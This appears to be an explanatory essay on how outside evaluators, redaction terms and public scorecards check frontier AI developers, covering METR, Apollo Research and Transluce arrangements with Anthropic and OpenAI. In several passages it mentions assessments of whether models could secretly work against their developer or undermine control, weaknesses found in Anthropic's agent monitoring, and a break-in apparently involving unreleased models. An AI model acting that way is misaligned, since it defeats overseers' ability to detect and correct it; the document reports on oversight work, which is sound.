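A late review can still influence the next model if the developer reuses the argument. But a safety case like DeepMind's goes out of date quickly. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say which results would invalidate its safety case.

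### From answering questions to offering a desk

Reviewers who can question the developer avoid much of this guesswork. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on them. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its public report.

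Embedded assessments go further because some risks arise before a model is finished. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and nobody can inspect those by sending the model questions.

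Two earlier visits had mixed results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site is of limited use if the developer doesn't give outsiders access to the important systems or the team is too small.

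In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models).

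In a paper for GovAI, Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that any such arrangement has to settle: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what becomes public, and who hears about serious concerns. The five arrangements settle these questions rather differently.

| Developer and assessor | What the assessor examines | Main limit on what the public can learn |
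|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions, but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed and can decline to confirm what its staff said |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers a single training run |
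| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### What the assessors may examine, and when

METR's access at Anthropic seems to be the broadest. Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is roughly what GovAI's researchers recommend. They want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers to give a reason whenever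 they refuse a request.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI decides what each assessor needs for a particular project. In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to. They have also provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.

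Transluce has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

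Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI instead presents them as fulfilling a White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers a much weaker commitment.

Apollo Research has criticised its own arrangement with OpenAI. It had announced that a team of six would work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Apollo now considers OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's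 head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result.

A narrow assessment can still be useful. If Apollo finds that one part of training rewards a model for undermining control, OpenAI has a problem to fix, even if Apollo saw little else. The narrow scope matters far more if Apollo finds no problem. OpenAI might cite that result as evidence that its models are safe, even though it would cover only the part of training that Apollo examined, and OpenAI decided how large that part would be.

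The length of a visit matters for a similar reason. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. Charnock and colleagues regard periodic visits only as a stopgap. They recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because developers change their models and monitoring so often that a good result can soon be out of date. A continuous presence also makes it easier to check whether a developer has fixed the problems assessors found. Anthropic has promised METR an ongoing arrangement of this kind, which will be more useful than a pilot if Anthropic keeps its promise.

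The GovAI paper also considers unannounced assessments, which start when the assessors choose. A company that knows the dates can tidy up its practices beforehand. The OpenAI pilots have agreed scopes, and those with Apollo and Transluce also have agreed lengths, so the pilots offer little protection against this. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed because its members may already be in the office when something goes wrong.

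### What the developer can keep out of a report

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. This was the main point of a French news story, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). A veto would let the company suppress an unwelcome conclusion. A right to redact is weaker, because the conclusion can appear even if the evidence for it cannot. How much weaker depends on what the developer may remove and whether the assessor may tell readers about the redactions.

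Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still judge them. These terms protect Apollo's criticism in principle, but a damaging finding will often depend on confidential information, so OpenAI could remove the evidence for a legitimate reason and still benefit from its absence.

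Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what employees tell it. It may publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it (officially confirms it) or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team routinely ignores a certain kind of warning. Apollo can publish the claim if it can verify it from the company's records. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

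There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken about parts of the company they don't know well, and readers might treat a casual remark as OpenAI's official position. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey showed that a few people's impressions may prove little. But conversations with staff are one of the main advantages of working inside a company, because employees know about habits and shortcuts that nobody writes down. The rule gives OpenAI the most control over that kind of information. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR instead used what employees said in interviews and tried to show readers which conclusions depended on it.

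Transluce faces the broadest restriction. It can test at least one unreleased model but cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, and OpenAI doesn't have to show that a particular result is sensitive. Outsiders know the least about these models, and the Hugging Face break-in involved unreleased ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. These could still lead to a change inside the company, but scholars and journalists could not examine the unpublished results.

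Delaying a report can also reduce its effect. Under the terms in OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company may ask its assessors to publish later. A short delay gives staff time to fix a security weakness before others can exploit it. A longer one could hold back a criticism until after the release of the model it concerns. The public would then read good objections to a decision the company had already carried out, as happened with the review of Gemini.

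The right to disclose limits is therefore very important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right and plans to document its conditions according to a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Apollo showed that the right has some force when it publicly criticised the company in December, while its pilot was still going on. Readers will now know to treat a reassuring report with caution, though they still won't know what a wider assessment would have found.

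Transluce takes a dispute over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, and it can approach the committee directly if the other steps fail. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it will adopt and how. This report would make the developer answerable, at least for the recommendations that the assessors are allowed to publish. They also want assessors to be able to take especially serious concerns to a government body if everything else has failed, a route that Transluce does not list.

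### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers can lose important evidence under such terms, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely publish its estimate of Anthropic's pace, but not most of the key evidence behind it. It listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

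Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a company that published ways to make AI research much faster would help its competitors do the same and increase the risk METR was investigating. Anthropic had said in October that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of its computing power and training were commercially sensitive. It offered outside evaluators deep access instead of publishing such information.

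Developers would probably not grant such access without some right to redact. People who work in a company's offices will come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest supervising assessors, restricting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also note that a developer can protect sensitive systems better on its own premises than when it gives outsiders remote access.

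Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". The objection is serious because much of that evidence was ambiguous. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report it honestly. Here they also have to trust METR's interpretation, which another expert might reasonably have disputed. Much like the six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, readers can examine the published argument but can't tell how good the rest of the evidence is.

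Another problem is that Anthropic made the redactions and benefited from them. Evidence about the speed of its research could have reassured investors before the share sale, or alarmed regulators. Nothing METR has published suggests that Anthropic hid evidence because it was embarrassing. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or a reputation, and only METR and Anthropic know the reason for these.

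METR's reviews support the argument that deep access produces better findings. METR needed the private version of the August report to show that Anthropic was less certain than it had told the public. In March, a single METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring and found weaknesses in a working system, while the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent more than five times as long and could find fault only with a document. However, anyone can check the DeepMind reviewers' criticism line by line, which is impossible for most of what METR saw in the autumn.

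Deep access doesn't always mean withholding so much from the public. In the spring exercise with four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The difference was probably due to the subject. The spring exercise dealt with the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that use them, which METR could describe without explaining how to build a better model. In November, METR was investigating how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing, so the most informative evidence was also likely to be the most useful to a competitor.

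Developers can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to share, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pretraining loss figures. Nobody outside has said whether METR's redacted evidence included anything similar. Still, Anthropic could review its redactions after a few months and publish whatever would no longer help competitors.

Charnock and colleagues want a narrowly defined right to redact, with the assessor keeping editorial control and telling readers which redactions are material to the conclusions. METR already tells readers this, but doing so did not restore the missing evidence. Anthropic describes the redactions its October terms allow as narrow, but they would probably still cover evidence that might speed up a competitor. It might help more to follow Barrett and colleagues' suggestion that a developer that has to keep evidence secret should say that the evidence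 exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. For the November assessment, Anthropic could let a second group of experts read the redacted material and say publicly whether they agree with METR's estimate.

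## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the critic

If Anthropic asked a second group of experts to read METR's redacted evidence, it would also have to choose the group. It could invite people who already shared its view, pay them well, and never hire them again if they disagreed. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that Anthropic was right, even if they had seen all the evidence.

A critic is independent to the extent that the developer cannot reward or punish them for their conclusions. A developer can gain this power in at least five ways.

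| Part of independence | What to ask | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picks the critic and the topic? | Invite someone sympathetic, or leave out the awkward subject |
| Payment | Whose money does the critic live on? | Pay more for good news, or only hire the lenient |
| Tenure | Who can end the work? | Stop it after a bad finding, or decline to renew it |
| Editorial control | Who decides what the report concludes? | Soften the wording |
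| Other business | What else does the critic sell to the developer, or hope to? | Threaten a larger contract |

Critics are often well protected in some of these ways and exposed in others. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked from published text, so DeepMind could not withdraw their access, but they also saw very little. A consultancy may control the full text of its report and still hope to sell the same developer a much larger contract later.

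### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements affect what auditors report comes from audits of industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to submit environmental audits. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect to lose the client to a more lenient one.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative to letting factories choose their auditors. In a two-year field experiment, they randomly put about half of 473 factories into a reformed system and left the rest as they were. Auditors in the reformed system were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure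 called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but about 59 per cent actually did. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Under the reforms, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

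Factories were randomly assigned to the reformed system, so the reforms almost certainly caused these differences. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has about AI evaluators. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the main results don't show how much each change contributed. A central pool without back-checks might have achieved far less, since nobody would have caught a careless or dishonest auditor.

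### What carries over to AI

Like auditors, evaluators who take no money still depend on the developer they assess. METR and Transluce refuse payment for their embedded work, but they need access to models, internal records and staff, and they lose it if the developer stops inviting them. Transluce has not yet settled the details of its planned return to OpenAI, so it will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next assessment. A central pool of fees would not reduce this dependence.

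So far there is no sign that critics have held back for this reason. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026 and had wider access by October, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI in the middle of its pilot. These examples are encouraging, but criticism that was withheld would be harder to notice. In Gujarat, the number of emissions readings just below the limit looked suspicious, but it took a second measurement to show how high the true emissions were, and AI evaluators' work is rarely checked in this way.

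AI evaluations are also harder to check than dust from a factory chimney, which can be measured and compared with a legal limit. A second team could rerun an evaluator's test on the same model and compare the scores, which would catch a fabricated or careless result. But this would not settle whether Anthropic was right to call a risk low, because honest experts can disagree about what the same scores mean.

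Random assignment requires a large supply of auditors who can do the same work. For example, six organisations might be able to assess a developer, but two have business ties with it and only one of the other four knows how to study a model's inner workings. If the assessment requires that skill, only one organisation is eligible and the choice cannot be random.

Gujarat's factories also had to accept an audit, whereas most AI developers can turn away an evaluator they dislike. Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, which might make it more realistic to assign auditors there. The factories also had reason to respond because a regulator would read the audits and could act on them. More honest reports about AI models might have much less effect if nobody with power over the developer has to read them.

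### Nonprofits, companies and consultancies

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI shows how an evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on its approval. OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff for the pilot, though it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. But OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for an objection, but they are broad enough that a company could use them to keep out a particularly difficult critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

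Evaluators who work on the developer's equipment may also reveal their methods to the developer. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that discussions of access usually focus on protecting the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. A developer that can see which tests an evaluator runs could prepare its next model for them, and evaluators who know this might hold back their best ideas.

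AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage that promotes AI auditing, accepts a little more from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This free use probably gives each company less influence than a fee would, because AVERI could manage without one company's models more easily than without fee income.

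In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price for their work, and says it generally charges one. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation.

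These rules exclude the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a client can influence a critic without tying payment to favorable findings. In Gujarat, the hope of another contract was probably enough to influence auditors. Apollo's best protection may be that its reputation would visibly suffer if it went easy on a client, unlike that of a little-known factory auditor.

Apollo Research previously helped to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming, a subject closely related to its current pilot. That work makes Apollo better at the job, because it knows the methods and their weak points. But Apollo could also find it awkward to conclude that a method it helped to study has failed.

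Goodfire is further from the usual idea of an outside critic. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report by *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's technical work can still be good, but it is best treated as help for OpenAI more than as a check on it.

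Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a large consultancy that has many other clients and could easily survive without an evaluation fee. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The evaluation fee is trivial next to that partnership. Accenture may well keep its evaluators away from its sales teams, but it has far more to lose from angering Anthropic than METR does.

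Government evaluators avoid most of these commercial ties. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to work on, along with seven principles. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). An assessor who kept to OpenAI's list could miss a risk that the company had overlooked. A government institute can set its own list, but it may still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Its government may also be keen to attract AI investment.

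### Conditions and levels of assurance

Four days before OpenAI's list appeared, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Under their conditions, no evaluator could belong to a developer, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings. Developers would have to use several evaluators, let them say publicly where they disagree and let them speak directly to the board.

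The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation. They say a developer should not sue an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators should have funding they can be confident of keeping if they reach one. These protections address evaluators' security in the role more directly than any of the published terms of OpenAI's pilots.

However, under the letter, developers may choose among evaluators who meet its conditions and pay them ordinary fees. A developer could therefore follow all the rules on payment and ownership, hire the two most lenient qualified organisations and replace them whenever their contracts ended. Some signatories lead organisations, including Transluce and AVERI, that would get more work if developers followed the letter. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have no such obvious interest. All signed in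 a personal capacity.

Brundage and colleagues had gone further on selection in January. They proposed standard terms of engagement to stop developers from seeking out favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. A new body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. OpenAI's terms for its November pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a body with power over auditors would probably need legislation.

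The same proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At the second level, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, which like the third is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

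Independence and assurance are separate, though they are easily confused. An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still have to take its word about which tests it ran, and so provide little assurance. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims is a good example, because the reviewers relied only on evidence in Anthropic's own report. The company's own employees could check every record and still face pressure to reach a convenient answer.

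### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can dismiss the employees METR talks to, though it cannot dismiss METR's staff. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted with three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for that investigation.

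OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled or how. The company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the matter a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

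The three researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Balesni in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information* and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

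Wang's case seems to be different. She said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, not that she had been in contact with METR. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it.

OpenAI did not publicly connect the dismissals to METR either. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it dismissed the employees for a serious breach of confidentiality or for being too open with a critic. It could have been both if OpenAI's rules were unclear about what its contact person was allowed to tell METR.

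The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside assessors. OpenAI continued the work and signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. No evidence links the dismissals to the limits OpenAI placed on its assessors' access in November.

The effect on other employees could matter more. Forlini reports that the three wrote about colleagues who were now afraid to speak up. An engineer who knows of a flaw has to weigh the value of telling an assessor against the risk of losing their job, and if they stay silent, the assessor's report won't show that anything was withheld. The Evaluator Forum's conditions call for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but they protect only the evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who talk to them. Developers could reduce the fear by writing down exactly what staff may tell an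 assessor and by giving written reasons when they dismiss someone over what they told one. OpenAI could also let someone both sides trust examine its evidence in this case.

### Are there enough independent experts?

A common objection to strict rules is that hardly anyone understands these models without having worked for or alongside the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats the necessary information and skills as a major constraint on who can design good tests, alongside conflicts of interest. Rules that excluded everyone with a past connection might leave developers with critics who don't know what to ask.

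Some useful criticism requires knowledge of how language models are trained. METR had to know how training can affect a model's written reasoning before it could ask the question that exposed Anthropic's mistake in 2025. But much useful criticism needs other kinds of expertise. A survey designer could have seen the flaw in an answer scale on which a 45 per cent chance counted as "unlikely". The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used methods from safety engineering that have little to do with language models. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting, which would let a team combine a few former insiders with specialists who have never depended on an AI company.

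Financial rules cannot remove social ties, though. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by a member of the AI safety community, complains that the community's main project, evaluating models, ended up helping the AI companies. People who share friends and professional circles with a developer's staff may be more lenient towards the developer. They may also be unusually worried about AI and therefore harsher, so the direction of this bias is unclear. The best safeguard is probably to include some reviewers from outside those circles.

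Cooling-off periods can significantly reduce the number of qualified people available in a small field. If 200 people are qualified and 40 of them move between developers and evaluators each year, a one-year wait would keep about 40 people, a fifth of the field, out of their new jobs at any time. A rule that barred people only from assessing their recent employer would exclude fewer of them, but they would still have a conflict of interest when assessing a competitor they hoped to join.

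Pooled funding, which Brundage has raised as a way to pay for auditing on a larger scale, would deal with a more direct conflict. An evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its income from one developer could lose that money over a harsh report. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else distributed the money, no single company could threaten to cut off an evaluator's income. The companies might still all prefer mild evaluators and agree to shrink the fund, so a levy that they cannot reduce would be safer than voluntary contributions.

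A third party could also assign evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accrediting evaluators and brokering their relationships with companies, and a broker could go further and choose the evaluator. A developer would still need some right to object, to protect its secrets, but it should have to give the broker a specific reason. Otherwise it could keep rejecting evaluators until it got the one it wanted. Because so few organisations are qualified, the broker would probably have to choose by skills relevant to the task rather than at random. The broker could still prevent a developer from dropping an evaluator because of its last report.

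Using several evaluators at once is the easiest remedy to adopt, and OpenAI already has four, but they mostly work on different questions. If Transluce misjudges OpenAI's tests for deception, Goodfire's study of the inner workings of models during training is unlikely to reveal the mistake. OpenAI therefore gets wider coverage but little of the checking that made the Gujarat reforms effective. It could get closer to a back-check by asking a second assessor to repeat a sample of the first one's work, without seeing the first result and without OpenAI choosing the sample.

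## Public criticism by scholars and civil-society groups

OpenAI can't screen or fire critics who have no contract with it, or redact their work, but it can usually ignore them. Criticism from scholars and campaigners can still harm a developer if people it depends on take the criticism seriously.

### Who can make criticism costly

Customers can buy from someone else if they recognise the problem and have a reasonable alternative. Businesses probably have more reason to ask questions than private users, because a company that builds an AI model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Those that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. This is weak evidence that business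 customers get developers to disclose more, because the groups were small and Amazon, which was in the higher-scoring group, scored only 39 out of 100.

Employees who agree with a public criticism can leave or argue for change from within. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. A critic who gets the facts wrong will probably not persuade employees, who know the company better. Even employees who agree may keep quiet if they fear dismissal.

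Investors care about a criticism if they expect it to lead to lawsuits, lost sales or new restrictions. They don't necessarily object to caution. According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it would hold back its next model. One rise in one company's shares is weak evidence of how investors would treat a long delay, but executives can't assume that investors would punish them for a short one.

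Journalists relay criticism to all these groups and need to explain it quickly. A letter grade is much easier to report than a list of 65 criteria, so most of the detail that would help a developer improve never reaches the public.

Legislators can turn a criticism into a legal obligation, but this is slow and requires wording precise enough for a law. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the first edition of their index for the European Union's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. Campaigners can also complain to regulators, as they did over OpenAI's restructuring, but the pressure then comes from a public authority.

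### The Gender Shades follow-up

One early study compared companies that critics had named with companies they had not. The critics were the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It ran products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The worst product misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women more than a third of the time, while all three were almost always right about lighter-skinned men.

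In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 per cent.

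Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, were making about as many mistakes as the named companies had made before it. This suggests that publicity led the named companies to fix their products, or at least to fix them sooner. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The researchers also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name. And the named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have improved their results on those more than on the pictures their customers would submit.

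Conditions were unusually good for the critics. They could test the products without special access, and a company could fix the fault without giving up any sales. The error rate also measured what the critics wanted to change, so a better score meant a better product, at least on those photographs. Most scorecards for AI developers instead measure what companies publish, which may be much less closely related to how they act.

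### Three rounds of the Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) aims to encourage developers to share more about how they build their models and how people use them. It awards one point for each of 100 items, such as the size of the training data or a policy for protecting whistleblowers. There have been three rounds so far.

| Round | Companies | Average score | Top score | Who compiled the evidence |
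|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The index clearly caused some of the rise in 2024. The researchers asked companies to write reports for it, and the companies used these reports to release new information on an average of 16.6 items each. This information earned three smaller developers about half of their points. But the change of method also matters, because in 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public.

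The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote most of the index. They added 55 new items, left only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had trained for. Fewer companies also took part. Only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached agreed to write a report, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as the rest.

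Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 rounds, and seven of them lost points. Mistral dropped by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Stricter marking could explain some of the losses, but not why companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. These withdrawals are the best evidence that some developers became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer disclosed how much data it had trained on.

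A high ranking in one round did little to keep a company transparent in later rounds. Of the six companies included in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

The researchers also sent companies their provisional scores and let them respond. In 2025 the final scores were 9.71 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of these points came from companies clarifying or correcting the researchers' information, so a higher score could mean that a company had put more work into its response. The index also produced some new disclosures. An earlier review found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the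 index with some of this change. However, they award the point for a description and don't test whether the protections work.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, a ranking can push the worst performers up to an acceptable level but has little effect on companies already well above the bottom.

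### Grades for frameworks and for companies

Stelling and her colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks in 2025 and found that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 per cent and the median company got 20. A developer has a weaker case for calling a demand unrealistic if a competitor has already met it. Because the grades cover a single point in time, they cannot show whether criticism led any company to improve.

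Stelling and colleagues also gave every company a specific suggestion on every criterion, which should be more useful than a grade to a developer that wants to improve. But they found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly justifying the changes. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat if the company doesn't explain what it changed and why.

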